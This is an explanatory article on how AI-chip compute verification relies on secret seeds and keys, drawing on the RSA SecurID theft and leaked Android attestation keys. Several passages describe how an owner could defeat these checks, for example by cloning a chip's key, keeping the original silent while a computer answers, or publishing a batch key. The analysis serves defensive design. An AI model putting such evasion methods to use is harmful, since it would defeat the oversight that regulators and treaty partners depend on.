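# Single points of compromise in the seeds and keys behind hardware-attested compute verification

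## How a chip proves itself with a secret, and who else holds it

Hardware-attested compute verification is a group of proposals for checking, from outside a data centre, what the AI chips inside it are doing. These chips are the specialised processors used to train and run large AI models. A regulator, a treaty partner or the chips' seller would send a challenge to a chip, and the chip would return a response that its owner could not have forged. Each scheme depends on a secret, either stored in the chip or held by an authority that certifies or licenses the chip. Anyone who copies the secret can forge responses that pass as genuine.

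### What a verifier wants to know

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and United States export controls restrict where the most powerful chips may go. Yet Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that regulators in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have relied on figures that companies report about themselves, and have no independent technical way to check them. Ansari surveys 20 mechanisms and rates software location checks as a near-term prospect, but classes on-chip meters, and attestation that could withstand a hostile state, as still needing research. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, list the verification of chip location and of computing workloads among the field's unsolved problems.

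A verifier mostly has four questions, and in each case the owner may have a reason to lie:

- Which chip is this? Software can report any serial number, so the verifier needs a reply that a different chip could not send. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe clusters in which each chip carries a cryptographic identity and checks its neighbours' identities before exchanging data with them.
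- Where is it? A buyer who has shipped chips on to a forbidden country can still write the old address on a form. One proposal has servers at known places time the chip's replies, because no signal outruns light. A stopwatch cannot tell the registered chip from some other machine nearby, though, so the reply also needs a signature.
- How much has it computed? A meter on the chip can count clock cycles or operations, but an owner who could edit the reading on its way out would shrink it.
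- Does it have a licence? Here the message runs the other way, from an authority to the chip, and the chip must be able to tell a real licence from one that the owner wrote.

### Shared seeds and key pairs

There are two common ways to make a message that only the holder of a secret could have made. They differ in what the verifier has to keep.

With a shared seed, the device and the verifier hold the same secret number and compute the same codes from it. Six-digit login codes that change every 30 seconds work this way. Under the rule in *TOTP* (M'Raihi, Machani and colleagues, 2011), the device counts the 30-second steps since the start of 1970, feeds the count and the seed into a scrambling function, and cuts the result down to a few digits. The count is 1 at 59 seconds past the start and 2 at 60 seconds, so the code changes. *HOTP Algorithm* (M'Raihi, 2005) works through the last step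 for an older version that counts logins instead of time. In its example, the scrambled output yields 1,357,872,921, and the device shows the last six digits, 872921. The verifier does the same calculation and accepts the code if the two match. RSA's much older SecurID tokens run on the same principle, according to Project Nayuki's *Time-based One-Time Password tools*.

An attacker without the seed can do little except guess. M'Raihi puts the chance of success at *sv*/10^*d*, where *s* is the number of consecutive codes the server will accept, *v* the number of tries it allows and *d* the number of digits. With six-digit codes, a server that accepts any of three codes and locks the account after ten tries gives a guesser a 30 in a million chance. Watching many genuine logins first hardly improves those odds. Because guessing is so unlikely to work, a sensible attacker tries to get the seed,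 which exists in at least two copies.

With a key pair, the verifier doesn't need a copy of the device's secret. The device signs messages with a private key, and the verifier holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them. In a toy version of RSA, a standard signature method, the public key is the numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is the number 7. To sign a meter reading of 4, the chip raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33, leaving a remainder of 16. It sends the reading 4 with the signature 16. The verifier raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the reading. If the owner changes the 4 to a 2, the signature no longer matches, and the owner needs the 7 to make a new one. With numbers this small, anyone can work out the 7. Real RSA keys are hundreds of digits long, and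 many systems use other mathematics, but the device still holds the private key and the verifier needs only the public one.

O'Gara and colleagues' proposal for counting compute relies on a key pair that the chip generates, ideally in a dedicated security module. The chip shares the public key before any measuring begins and signs each reading with the private key.

### Remote attestation, step by step

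A signature shows that a message came from a holder of the key, but not that approved software took the reading. Remote attestation is meant to show this by having the hardware sign a statement about what it is and what it is running. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023) describe the general pattern in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, written for the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that writes internet standards.

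1. The verifier sends the device a fresh random number, a nonce. The device has to include this number in what it signs, so the owner cannot play back a recording of last month's good answer. A signed timestamp could do the same job, but many devices have no clock that the protected part of the chip can rely on.
2. The device measures its software, which usually means computing a short fingerprint of the code. It works upwards in layers. Code in read-only memory measures the program that starts the machine, and that program measures the core of the operating system before handing over to it. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that keeps code and data from the machine's own operator, can do this work.
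3. The protected part of the device signs the fingerprints and the nonce with its attestation key, which the rest of the machine must not be able to read.
4. The verifier checks whose key that is. The manufacturer has signed a certificate which states, in effect, that this public key belongs to a chip it made. The key behind that certificate may have a certificate of its own from a higher key, and so on up to a root key, whose public half the verifier stored in advance. The verifier checks each link of this chain, and also checks that nobody has revoked a certificate in it, that is, announced that it no longer deserves trust.
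5. The verifier compares the fingerprints with reference values, a list of fingerprints for software it approves of. If they match, it accepts the statement.

Nvidia already builds a chain of this kind into its H100 chips for customers of shared clouds. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge a small weakness in the pattern. The nonce shows that the signature is new, but the device may have taken the measurement much earlier, for instance when it last started up.

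Suppose somebody has copied the attestation key onto an ordinary computer. When the nonce arrives, the computer signs it. It also copies the expected fingerprints from the list of reference values, without measuring anything, and signs those too. It then attaches the chip's genuine certificate. The verifier finds the right nonce, a valid signature, an unbroken chain of certificates and the expected fingerprints, so it accepts the statement. The fresh nonce doesn't prevent this, because it guards against replayed recordings, and a computer with the key can sign a new nonce itself. Engineers would call this computer a cloned token, meaning a second device that gives the same answers as the first.

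### Where a secret can leak

The obvious place to look for the key is the device. Birkholz and colleagues describe protections ranging from a simple barrier inside the operating system, through TEEs, to special hardware that resists people who open the chip, disturb its power supply or measure the signals it gives off. How much protection a chip needs depends on who might want the key and how long they have with the chip.

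A factory has to put the key on the chip before the device reaches anyone. If the factory generates keys on its own machines and copies them onto the chips, each key exists unencrypted somewhere in the building. Encrypting the key in transit requires another key, which also has to be installed securely. Birkholz and colleagues call this problem recursive and observe that in practice it ends in some physical barrier, which can be as simple as a locked door. A chip that generates its own private key and never releases it avoids most of this problem, but its public key still has to reach the manufacturer to be certified. An attacker who can substitute their own public key along the way gets a real certificate for it without stealing any secret.

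The verifier's database needs much more protection when it holds seeds than when it holds public keys. A forger gains nothing by only reading a list of public keys, though he can register a false device if he can add a line to it. A list of seeds must be kept secret as well as protected from alteration. M'Raihi describes two ways of keeping seeds. The server can store a separate random seed for every device, or it can store a single master secret and compute each device's seed from that secret and the device's serial number when needed. The master secret is easier to guard because it fits inside one tamper-resistant box, but a thief who obtains it can rebuild the seed of any device whose serial number he knows.

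Issuers, the organisations that sign certificates or licences, also hold secret keys. A thief who copies an issuer's key doesn't need to open any chips. If the key signs certificates, the thief can generate a new key pair on a laptop and sign a certificate for a chip that never existed. A licence issuer's key lets the thief write licences for real chips.

The root key is at the top of the chain. No higher key can revoke it, so if it is stolen, every verifier must replace its stored root with a new one.

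### The scope of a compromise

The scope of a compromise is how many devices one stolen secret lets an attacker produce false proofs for, and for how long. Thefts that look alike can differ greatly in scope, depending on how the designers distributed the secrets.

| Secret that a thief copies | Devices for which false proofs pass | What it takes to repair |
|---|---|---|
| One device's own seed or private key | That device | Revoke one key |
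| A batch key (one attestation key in many devices) | The whole batch | Revoke the key, which also cuts off the honest devices |
| The verifier's database of seeds | Every device in the database | Give every device a new seed |
| A master secret for seeds | Every device whose seed derives from it, including devices not yet built | Revoke all the seeds, or change to another master secret |
| An issuer key | Any device the thief invents in that issuer's name | Revoke the issuer's certificate and certify the honest devices again |
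| A root key | Everything below it | Put a new root into every verifier |

Someone who copies a key can forge messages with it until the last verifier stops accepting the key, even if each message is short-lived. A login code expires after about half a minute, but the seed behind it works for the life of the token, so anyone who holds the seed can compute next year's codes today. Revocation helps only after somebody notices the theft, and a copied key is harder to notice than a stolen chip because nothing is missing. Even after a key is revoked, a verifier that never fetches the list of revoked keys will keep accepting forgeries.

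Designers can limit in advance how much a single compromise exposes. M'Raihi suggests giving each device several seeds from several master secrets, with one master secret in use and the others stored securely in pieces held by different people. After a theft, the server switches to another master secret, and nobody has to replace the devices. A verifier can also store the public keys of particular devices and trust only those devices, which Birkholz and colleagues recommend where physical possession matters. A thief with the manufacturer's issuer key then gains nothing by certifying nonexistent chips, although the verifier has to maintain a much longer list. For hardware flaws, O'Gara and colleagues propose a wide variety of chip designs, so that a method that breaks one design works on only a fraction of the chips. They also count on turnover, because attackers must keep starting again if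 owners replace AI chips after about three years.

The number of compromised devices can understate the harm. Suppose a treaty limits how many chips may train one model together. O'Gara and colleagues note that a few compromised devices could link officially separate clusters by passing averaged training updates between them. The other chips in both clusters could continue to report accurately.

### The owner as adversary

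Most security hardware protects its owner, or the customer who rents it, from other people. The holder of a login token, for example, does not want a second copy of its seed to exist. O'Gara and colleagues' central caution about existing components is that engineers designed them to keep users' secrets from outsiders, while in compute verification the users themselves may be the attackers. The owner of a metered AI chip might pay a good deal for a second copy of its key.

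Birkholz and colleagues remark that a verifier may reasonably trust a device on its own premises and distrust the same device on somebody else's, because a person who holds a device can attack it in ways that a remote attacker cannot. In compute verification, the devices nearly always sit for years in a building that the inspected party controls. Today's chips do not protect against this threat. A RAND report quoted by Ansari found that the security features of the H100 "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Their purpose was to separate the customers of a shared cloud from one another.

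Ansari thinks the seriousness of this weakness depends on the attacker. Companies that want to avoid fees or reporting will mostly look for flaws in software and in the logic of licence checks, which current techniques can in principle deal with. Well-funded groups outside government can physically attack selected chips. States have laboratories that can take a chip apart, but Ansari considers it economically implausible that even a state would do this to thousands of chips one at a time, and worries more about a back door added to a whole production run during design or manufacture. On this view, resistance can be imperfect as long as cheating costs companies and private groups more than compliance, and a state's tampering leaves traces for inspectors to find, much as in nuclear inspection.

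That standard is reasonable when each chip holds only its own key, because an owner who spends heavily to open one chip can then fake answers only for that chip. If the chip holds a batch key, the same expense lets the owner fake answers for the whole batch, and the argument from cost is much weaker. Physical traces of tampering are also less useful. Chips in large clusters fail regularly, so an owner could open one, report it as broken and destroy it. The verifier would then remove an individual key from its list, making the owner's copy worthless, but would have to keep a batch key valid for the chips that still worked.

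## The 2011 theft of RSA SecurID seeds

In March 2011 RSA, an American security company, disclosed that intruders had copied data about SecurID, the login token it sold to banks, government agencies and arms manufacturers. About 40 million tokens were in use in 2009. RSA kept copies of the tokens' seeds, so the thieves did not need to open any tokens.

### How the token worked, and why RSA had the seeds

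A SecurID token is a small sealed device with a clock and a display. According to RSA's description, quoted in Good Enough Security's *RSA SecurID debacle why it happened* (2011), each token combines a unique key with an algorithm to produce a new code every 60 seconds. That key is the seed, and the customer's login server holds a copy of it. The user normally types a PIN along with the code, although the security company Sophos notes that not every customer required one. Sophos also points out that a correct code shows that the user knows the seed and the algorithm, although it is supposed to show that the user has the token. The algorithm had been public for years, so the seed was the only secret in the device.

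The token takes no input (Bowers, Juels and colleagues, *Drifting Keys*, 2013), so a customer could not load a seed into it after delivery. RSA installed the seed at the factory and sent the customer a matching copy for its server. RSA could then have deleted its own copy. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2021, after the ten-year confidentiality agreements of RSA's staff had expired, that the company instead kept the seeds as a backup in case a customer's server failed or the disc with its seeds was damaged. RSA stored them on one guarded server that staff called the seed warehouse.

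Each seed existed in the token, on the customer's server and at RSA. A thief who broke into a customer's server could imitate that customer's tokens. The same effort at RSA could yield every customer's seeds, and customers could neither protect RSA's copies nor check how well RSA was protecting them.

### From the break-in to the replacement offer

The intruders got in through an e-mail with a malicious spreadsheet attached. Schneier on Security's *Details of the RSA Hack* relays the security firm F-Secure's view that the e-mail was poorly made. It posed as a message from a recruiting site and asked the reader, in one line of text, to open the file. Cybereason's podcast transcript *The Untold Story of the RSA Breach Part 2* adds that the intruders entered RSA's network through a partner that did human resources work, and that they got encrypted data out past a tool that should have blocked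 it. By Greenberg's account, they spent nine hours copying seeds from the warehouse to a machine outside the company.

RSA disclosed the attack on 17 March. Krebs on Security (2011) quotes its statement that an "extremely sophisticated cyber attack" had extracted information related to SecurID. According to RSA, the information did not allow a successful direct attack on any customer, but could weaken a customer's login system "as part of a broader attack". The company did not say what the information was.

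Customers needed to know what had been stolen to decide how to respond. If the thieves had taken only design documents, the tokens were still sound, but if they had taken seeds, the tokens were worth replacing at once. *The RSA SecurID Problem* (2011), a post on a Columbia University website, described several possible scenarios, some serious and some not, as questions for customers to ask their vendors. A few days after the disclosure, Securology's *RSA SecurID Breach* (2011) based its threat model on the assumption that the seed records had been stolen, which it described as probable.

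In late May somebody attacked Lockheed Martin, the largest American arms manufacturer. The first public report, Cringely's *InsecureID no more secrets* (2011), withheld the contractor's name, which Reuters then published. Lockheed said it had lost no customer, programme or employee data. It replaced 45,000 tokens.

On 6 June, 81 days after the first disclosure, RSA's executive chairman Art Coviello published a letter to customers. Route Fifty's *RSA confirms its tokens used in Lockheed hack* reports that he offered new tokens to customers "with concentrated user bases" that mainly protected intellectual property and corporate networks. Companies whose tokens were held by a large, dispersed public, such as banks, could instead get help with risk-based authentication, which looks for unusual logins and transactions. Bowers and colleagues, two of whom worked at RSA's research laboratory, later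 put the number of replaced tokens in the millions. EMC, RSA's parent company, reported that dealing with the breach cost about $66 million in the second quarter of 2011.

Stolen seeds took longer to replace than stolen passwords, which a website can ask its users to change the same day. RSA had to manufacture and ship new tokens, and each customer then had to hand them out and register them. Until a customer disabled an old token, its stolen seed could still be used to generate valid codes. For most of that spring, RSA told customers that its existing advice was enough.

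### What RSA confirmed and what others reported

Coviello confirmed in his letter that Lockheed Martin's attackers had used data taken from RSA. He called this "the only confirmed use to date" of that data and denied that the attack revealed any new weakness in SecurID.

The evidence about two other arms manufacturers is weaker. L-3 Communications told staff in an April 2011 internal memo, which leaked to Wired, that attackers were using the compromised SecurID information against the company, but did not say whether they had got in. Northrop Grumman abruptly shut off remote access to its network in late May, according to Fox News, and declined to say whether anyone had attacked it. Press reports linked these events to the Lockheed attack and inferred that someone was using cloned tokens against all three companies. Route Fifty noted that Coviello's letter did not mention L-3. Northrop's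 shutdown is suggestive at best, since a company might well close its remote access as a precaution after hearing about the attack on a competitor.

RSA said almost as little about the seeds. Two years later, Bowers and colleagues still described the theft of seeds as speculation, encouraged by the replacement of so many tokens. They wrote that the breach "purportedly" led to an attempt to clone tokens at Lockheed. Greenberg's interviews with former staff are the main public evidence that the thieves copied the seeds. The staff's accounts fit well with RSA's decision to replace tokens, because replacing a token makes little sense unless its seed may have been compromised.

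### What a thief needed besides the seed

RSA said in March, correctly, that the intruders could not complete an attack without further information that only its customers held. This information had two parts.

A thief with a list of seeds can't tell from it who carries which token. The list may give serial numbers, but only the customer's server links a serial number to a user account. A friend of Cringely's who protected a company's network compared a seed without an account to a key whose lock nobody has identified. The customer's server may also require the user's PIN.

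Neither of these was as hard to get as a seed. Route Fifty reported that researchers believed the Lockheed attackers had captured one user's login name, PIN and several codes from a computer used for remote work. Two codes from the same token are nearly always enough to find its seed on the list. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so about 40 of the 40 million seeds would produce any given code in a given minute, and the chance that any of the wrong ones also fits a second code is around 1 in 25,000. Once the thief has found the seed, they can compute that user's codes for as long as the token remains valid.

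Without the seeds, the same intrusion into the user's computer would have been much less useful, because each captured code expires within about a minute. The token was meant to prevent anyone from logging in with a stolen PIN alone, but after the breach, an attacker who held a matched seed needed only the PIN to enter the network.

A compute-verification scheme built on shared seeds would have even less protection if the seeds were stolen, because a chip has no user to supply a PIN. The verifier would probably store each chip's serial number and registered owner next to its seed, since it has to know which chip is answering. Anyone who copied that database would have both the seeds and the record of which chip each one belongs to. Databases of chip fingerprints, which some location schemes use, would need the same protection as the seed database.

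### Seeds that the manufacturer never sees

The theft put customers at risk because RSA kept a backup copy of their seeds. One solution is for the manufacturer to ship blank tokens and keep no seeds at all. Each customer generates random seeds on its own machine, loads one into each token and puts the matching list on its server. A break-in at the manufacturer would then expose no seeds, and a thief would have to attack customers one at a time. A single theft from a customer like Lockheed would have taken at most 45,000 seeds, compared with the 40 million lost in the RSA theft.

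The losses may be smaller but still frequent, because each customer's server holds all of its own users' seeds, and many customers guard their servers less well than a security company would. Customers also no longer have the manufacturer's backup, so they have to make their own and protect that copy too. The token needs an interface for loading a seed, and that interface must not let anyone read the seed back out or replace it undetected later.

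Letting customers generate their own seeds would not work for AI chips, because the customer is the party under inspection. An owner who generated a chip's seed could keep a copy and use it to run a clone. The verifier would have to generate the seeds and load them before the chips reached the buyer, and a break-in at the verifier would still expose every seed. The key pairs described earlier avoid this problem if each chip makes its own private key and never releases it.

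### Splitting a secret between two servers

In October 2012 RSA announced Distributed Credential Protection (DCP), which splits each secret into two scrambled halves and stores them on separate servers. RSA (2012) promised in its press release that a thief who broke into only one server would get nothing useful, and that the servers could check a login without putting the halves back together. The idea of splitting secrets was about 30 years old, according to Route Fifty's *Divide the password process to defend against attacks* (2012), but RSA claimed that DCP was the first commercial product to use it.

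The press release does not give the mathematics, but RSA's laboratory had published a protocol of the same kind nine years earlier. In *A New Two-Server Approach for Authentication with Short Secrets* (2003), Brainard, Juels and colleagues call the servers Blue and Red. For a simplified example, suppose the user's password becomes 4,821 after scrambling, and that all sums keep only their last four digits.

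1. To register, the user's computer picks a random number, say 7,350. It sends Red the 7,350. It adds the two numbers, which gives 12,171, and sends Blue the last four digits, 2,171.
2. To log in, the computer scrambles the typed password again and picks a fresh random number, say 1,964. Red gets 1,964. Blue gets 4,821 + 1,964 = 6,785.
3. Each server subtracts the new number from the old one. Red computes 7,350 − 1,964 = 5,386. Blue computes 2,171 − 6,785, which is −4,614, or 5,386 once 10,000 is added to make it positive.
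4. The results match, so the password was right. A wrong password that scrambled to 4,822 would have left Blue with 5,385.

Red's number is random and unrelated to the password. Blue's number is the password plus something random, so a thief who has only Blue's number learns nothing about the password.

In the last step, the servers must compare their results without revealing them to each other. Suppose a thief controls Blue and logs in with a wrong password that he knows scrambles to 4,822. If Red sent over its 5,386, he would see that Blue's 5,385 was smaller by 1 and conclude that the true value was 4,821. Brainard and colleagues therefore have the servers mask their results with a variant of Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a standard way for two parties to agree on a secret number over an open line. Each server learns only whether the results match. A thief with full control of one server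 can do essentially no better than guess passwords at the login page, and the system can lock an account after three bad guesses.

The split also allows a repair that RSA's token customers never had. If both servers add the same random number, say 3,000, to their halves, Blue's becomes 5,171 and Red's becomes 350. The difference is still 4,821, so logins work as before. A thief who stole Blue's old half and later steals Red's new one gets 2,171 − 350 = 1,821, which is useless. RSA advertised this as available "at the push of a button". A thief has to steal both halves between two of these changes, so operators who make them often leave him little time, even if they never detect him.

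A thief who breaks into both servers still gets everything. The protection depends on the two servers failing separately, and two machines with the same software and the same administrators may well fail together. Brainard and colleagues recommend running them on different operating systems or, better, in different organisations. RSA's product let customers put both servers inside one company, in separate domains, or keep one on their premises and the other in the cloud. The design also reduces reliability, because both servers have to be working before anyone can log in, and the 2003 protocol's only remedy for a failed server is to keep spares.

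Critics thought that RSA's product addressed the wrong security problem. Silicon UK reported that a former employee criticized it at its launch, and the Off the Wall Security blog post *RSA Distributed Credential Protection* (2012) made the same objection, though it praised the secret splitting. The Lockheed attack lends this view some support, because if the attackers took the PIN from the user's own computer, no arrangement of servers would have protected it.

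It is also unclear whether DCP would have protected the seeds. RSA's marketing manager, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2012), listed passwords, PINs and the answers to security questions. The press release adds "other credentials and secrets" without naming token seeds. A plausible reason for the omission is that token codes are harder to check this way than passwords. Checking a password only requires testing whether two values are equal, which the protocol above can do while both values are in pieces. To check a token's code, a server has to feed the seed and the time into a scrambling function, and neither piece of a split seed will produce the right code. Cryptographers have ways to compute such a function jointly on split inputs, but they require much more computation than a subtraction.

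A verifier of AI chips could get most of the benefit more simply by putting two independent seeds in each chip and giving one to each of two agencies. The agencies would accept a reading only if both codes were correct, and someone who stole one agency's seeds could not forge the other's code. Threshold signatures offer similar protection for the keys that sign certificates and licences.

### Keys that drift apart

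Splitting makes theft harder but doesn't reveal a successful theft, because the server can't tell a cloned token from the original. To make clones detectable, Bowers and colleagues proposed adding a second, very short key that the token changes at random over time. A clone starts with the same short key but changes it using different random draws, so the two keys soon differ.

In one of their examples, the drifting key has seven bits, one for each day of the week. Each day, the token replaces that day's bit with a new random 0 or 1. Suppose a thief copies everything in the token on a Saturday night, the owner logs in on Wednesday night, and the thief tries to log in on Friday. By Wednesday the token has replaced four bits, and the server has received the results through the owner's login. The thief has to guess all four, and has a 1 in 16 chance of succeeding. If he succeeds, the server may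 still detect the theft later. It has not yet received the real Thursday and Friday bits, so it accepts whatever the thief sends for them, but it can compare those values with the token's when the owner logs in on Saturday. To stay hidden, the thief must have guessed all six bits correctly, which has a 1 in 64 chance.

In general, if each bit has two values and the token changes one every *d* days, a thief has a 1/2^*n* chance of passing a server that last heard from the real token *t* days after the theft, where *n* is the number of whole intervals of *d* days in *t*. This holds until the token has redrawn the entire key. Bowers and colleagues also prove that, for a natural class of attack timings, no other schedule does better in every case than evenly spaced changes, because a thief can take advantage of any period when changes are slower.

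People type these codes by hand and won't type much more than the usual eight digits, so Bowers and colleagues let the token hide as little as one extra bit in those digits at each login. The token uses a rule it shares with the server to select some bits of its drifting key, then reports whether their sum is odd or even. With the key 1011001, running from Sunday to Saturday, selecting Sunday, Tuesday and Wednesday gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which is odd, so the token sends a 1. The server collects these bits over many logins and raises an alarm if no possible history of the key fits them all. Each bit hidden this way makes the login code slightly easier to guess.

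To see how this might work in an office, the researchers simulated thefts using three months of login records from a large company, covering nearly 56,000 tokens between March and June 2012. They simulated a theft from every token ten times for each setting, and assumed a strong thief who could wait for moments when the code revealed as little as possible. In one setting, the token changed a bit every three days and the thief waited at least nine days before using the clone. The server caught 36 per cent of attacks when each code carried one hidden bit, and 78 per cent when it carried three. The best achievable figures against such a thief were 50 and 87.5 per cent, and the server fell short largely because many people did not log in often enough to keep it up to date. Across all settings, the server caught between 18 and 85 per cent of attacks.

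That is poor protection for any single account. Bowers and colleagues recommend the method mainly as a way to detect thefts like the one at RSA, where the thief has thousands of seeds and wants to use more than one. Even at the lowest rate of 18 per cent, a thief who used 20 clones would have about a 2 per cent chance of avoiding an alarm, if the cases are independent. With an alarm of this kind in the spring of 2011, RSA's customers could have learned that somebody was using their seeds without waiting for RSA to tell them.

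The scheme fails completely against a thief who strikes before the next bit changes. The alarm doesn't show which device is the clone, so a server that locks the account also locks out the honest user, and it sometimes comes only after the thief has gained access. The token also needs new hardware to supply true randomness. EMC received a patent on a related method, Rivest and Juels's *Key Update with Compromise Detection*, in 2014. A later signing scheme called SplitKey has a similar check. In Pankova's description, the client and the server share a random string, which the client sends with each signature for the server to verify.

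AI chips have network connections and computing power to spare, so they would not have the token's worst constraint. Bowers and colleagues mention an earlier proposal by Itkis, tamper-evident signatures, in which a device periodically generates an entirely new random key pair and signs the new public key with the old private one. A thief's chain of keys differs from the real chain after the first change, and nobody can guess a full key as they might guess a bit. Bowers and colleagues rejected this for login tokens because the signatures are long and take real computation, but the added load would be very small for a data centre.

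The larger problem is that every scheme of this kind relies on both devices reporting to the verifier. That is a fair assumption after a theft from the verifier's database, because honest owners keep their chips reporting and any clone's reports will eventually conflict with theirs. But an owner who clones his own chip can keep the original silent. He might copy its secrets, ship the chip abroad, and have an ordinary computer answer in its place. The computer would generate its own random bits, the verifier would record them as the chip's normal drift, and the original would never send a conflicting report.

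## Leaked attestation keys in Android phones

Each SecurID token had its own seed, but makers of Android phones deliberately put the same attestation key into batches of 100,000 or more phones. Anyone with one leaked key could therefore imitate any phone in that batch. Google has since moved new phones to individual keys, but phones with shared keys cannot switch.

Android is probably the largest system that uses remote hardware attestation. *DroidCCT* (Moghimi, Mihai and colleagues, 2026) reports that billions of devices use Android's key store, which protects apps' keys.

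### What a phone can prove

A banking app can ask the phone to generate a key pair and keep the private key in secure hardware, where malicious software can't copy it. Until Android 7.0 introduced key attestation, the bank's server had no reliable way to check that the key was there rather than in ordinary memory, according to *Key and ID attestation*, part of Google's documentation for the Android Open Source Project.

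The secure hardware now signs a certificate for the app's key with the phone's attestation key. The certificate contains the server's challenge and states how apps may use the key and which security patches the phone has. It also gives the state of the software that started the phone, as one of four colors. Green means the manufacturer's own software passed every check, and yellow means the software passed against a key the owner had installed. Orange means the owner has unlocked the bootloader and may have changed any of the software, and red means a check failed. A cautious bank might accept only phones in the green state.

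In Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, Google tells app makers that if a certificate chain leads to Google's root key and none of its certificates has been revoked, the app's key is in "hardware that Google believes to be secure". Google makes no promise about chains that end in any other root. Phones that launched before Android 7.0 produce certificates in the same format, but sign them with a key that anyone can read in Android's source code, so those certificates prove nothing. Certificates signed with a leaked attestation key also prove nothing, but the verifier may not know about the leak.

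In most phones, the secure hardware is a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the main processor. Google rates TEEs as highly resistant to remote attacks but only moderately resistant to direct attacks on the hardware. StrongBox, a separate security processor, is highly resistant to both, but Moghimi and colleagues found it in only 11.5 per cent of the premium and mid-range phones from 2024.

Few apps request attestation themselves. *KeyDroid* (2025), a survey of Android apps, found that apps requested it for 0.98 per cent of the keys they created. Many more services depend on it indirectly. *Upgrading Android Attestation* (Bires, 2022) mentions digital car keys, identity documents and SafetyNet, Google's service for telling apps whether a phone has been altered.

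### Why 100,000 phones share a key

Starting with Android 8.0, manufacturers had to install batch keys from Google in each phone, as Barnes and Willden (2019) of Google's Android security team explain in *Trust but verify attestation with revocation*. Each phone received two keys, one for each of two signature methods.

A separate key for every phone would have limited the damage from a leak, but it would also have identified the phone. If a woman's phone sent the same certificate to her bank and to a dating app, the two companies could compare certificates and conclude that they had the same customer, even if she had given them different names. She also could not delete a key installed at the factory the way she could delete a tracking cookie.

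Google's compatibility rules therefore require manufacturers to share each attestation key among enough phones that nobody can use it to identify a single phone. The Android Open Source Project's *9.11. Keys and Credentials*, from the rules for Android 9, suggests using one key for all phones of a model until the manufacturer has made 100,000 of them, after which it may use a different key for each 100,000. If the bank and the dating app find matching certificates, they learn only that each has a customer with a phone from the same batch.

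This rule also sets a minimum for the damage from a leak. A manufacturer that sells a million phones of one model and changes keys as often as the suggestion allows uses ten batch keys, so whoever copies one can imitate a tenth of those phones. Smaller batches would reduce that share but also make each phone easier to recognise.

Android can also attest to a phone's serial number. The TEE keeps a protected record of the number from the factory and signs only that number. But it signs with the shared key, so the signature proves only that a holder of that key made the statement. Anyone with a copy of the key could bypass the TEE and sign for any serial number.

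AI chips don't need this kind of anonymity, since the verifier wants to know which chip is responding. A chip maker might still use batch keys to simplify production, but it would risk a large leak without gaining any privacy.

### Revoking a key that honest phones still use

Some manufacturers failed to protect their batch keys, and copies leaked, according to A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes*, a guide for services that check phone attestations. Until Google revoked a leaked key, any device using a copy could pass as a genuine phone with unaltered software.

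A-SIT Plus thinks leaked keys did little harm to most services. Criminals who want to infect thousands of strangers' phones have easier methods, such as phishing, and would need a steady supply of keys that Google had not yet revoked. A leaked key is more useful to somebody who has modified their own phone and wants a service to accept it anyway. This is less reassuring for compute verification, because an AI chip's owner could likewise modify the chip and might want a verifier to accept it.

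Each attestation certificate originally contained the address of a list of revoked keys, but Google found this too inflexible. In 2019 it introduced a single public list of every attestation key that is no longer valid. Each entry marks a key as permanently revoked or temporarily suspended, and can give a reason, such as a leaked key, a software flaw or a compromise of the authority that issued the certificate. Google finds leaks by analysing attestation data, checking public websites and taking reports from researchers. It usually revokes a key within several days of discovering the leak.

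Revoking a leaked key also affects the legitimate phones in its batch, because they sign with the same key. If three people use a leaked key from a batch of 100,000 phones, stopping them means rejecting attestations from all the other phones too. XDA Developers' *Google’s Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13* warned that owners could lose access to some protected content through no fault of their own. If Google leaves the key valid, every service that relies on attestation stays exposed.

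Google usually delays revoking a leaked key if it can first give the affected phones new keys securely, and it considers how many phones are affected when deciding how fast to act. So a larger batch may keep a leaked key valid for longer, as well as making it more useful. In compute verification, a hostile owner could publish a batch key, forcing the verifier to either accept forgeries or stop trusting the meters in other companies' data centres.

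Google's documentation gives no totals for revocations, and the length of the public list is a poor measure of the damage. Each entry identifies one certificate but doesn't record how many phones share its key. The list's format also lets Google remove entries after their certificates expire, so a current count could miss earlier leaks.

A-SIT Plus argues that not every phone with a factory key is suspect, because many manufacturers installed their keys in ways that made a copy useless on another device. A-SIT Plus advises services to check the revocation list every time and, where the stakes are higher, to consider accepting only phones that use Google's newer method.

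### Certificates that last two months

Google calls the newer method remote key provisioning. Bires gives two main reasons for it. Google wanted to be able to restore trust in a phone after a compromise, and it wanted manufacturers to stop handling private attestation keys in their factories. It works as follows:

1. In the factory, the phone derives a key pair from a secret that no other phone has. The private key never leaves the secure hardware. The manufacturer reads out the public key and uploads it to Google.
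2. When the owner first connects the phone to the internet, the phone generates several new key pairs to use as attestation keys. It gets a challenge from Google's server and returns a signed request for certificates. A chain of signatures links this request to the public key from the factory.
3. The server checks the request against the factory record and signs certificates for the new keys. Google can refuse phones that run software it knows to be compromised.
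4. The phone stores the certificates and uses a different attestation key for each app.
5. The certificates generally last for up to two months. When they expire, or when the phone runs out of keys, it returns to the second step.

The Android Open Source Project's *Remote Provisioning HAL*, the design document for this system, also allows a manufacturer to sign certificates for its phones' factory keys itself instead of uploading each key. The manufacturer must first pass an audit of its factory's physical security, its signing equipment and its plans for handling incidents. Google prefers the upload, which leaves the manufacturer without a signing key that an attacker could steal.

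If somebody copies one of the phone's temporary attestation keys, forgeries made with it stop working after about two months at most, provided that the verifier checks the expiry date. This is true even if nobody notices the theft and the verifier never fetches the revocation list. Expiry doesn't stop somebody who copies the secret from the first step, because they can keep requesting new certificates until Google refuses. But they can imitate only that one phone, and Google can revoke its keys without affecting other phones.

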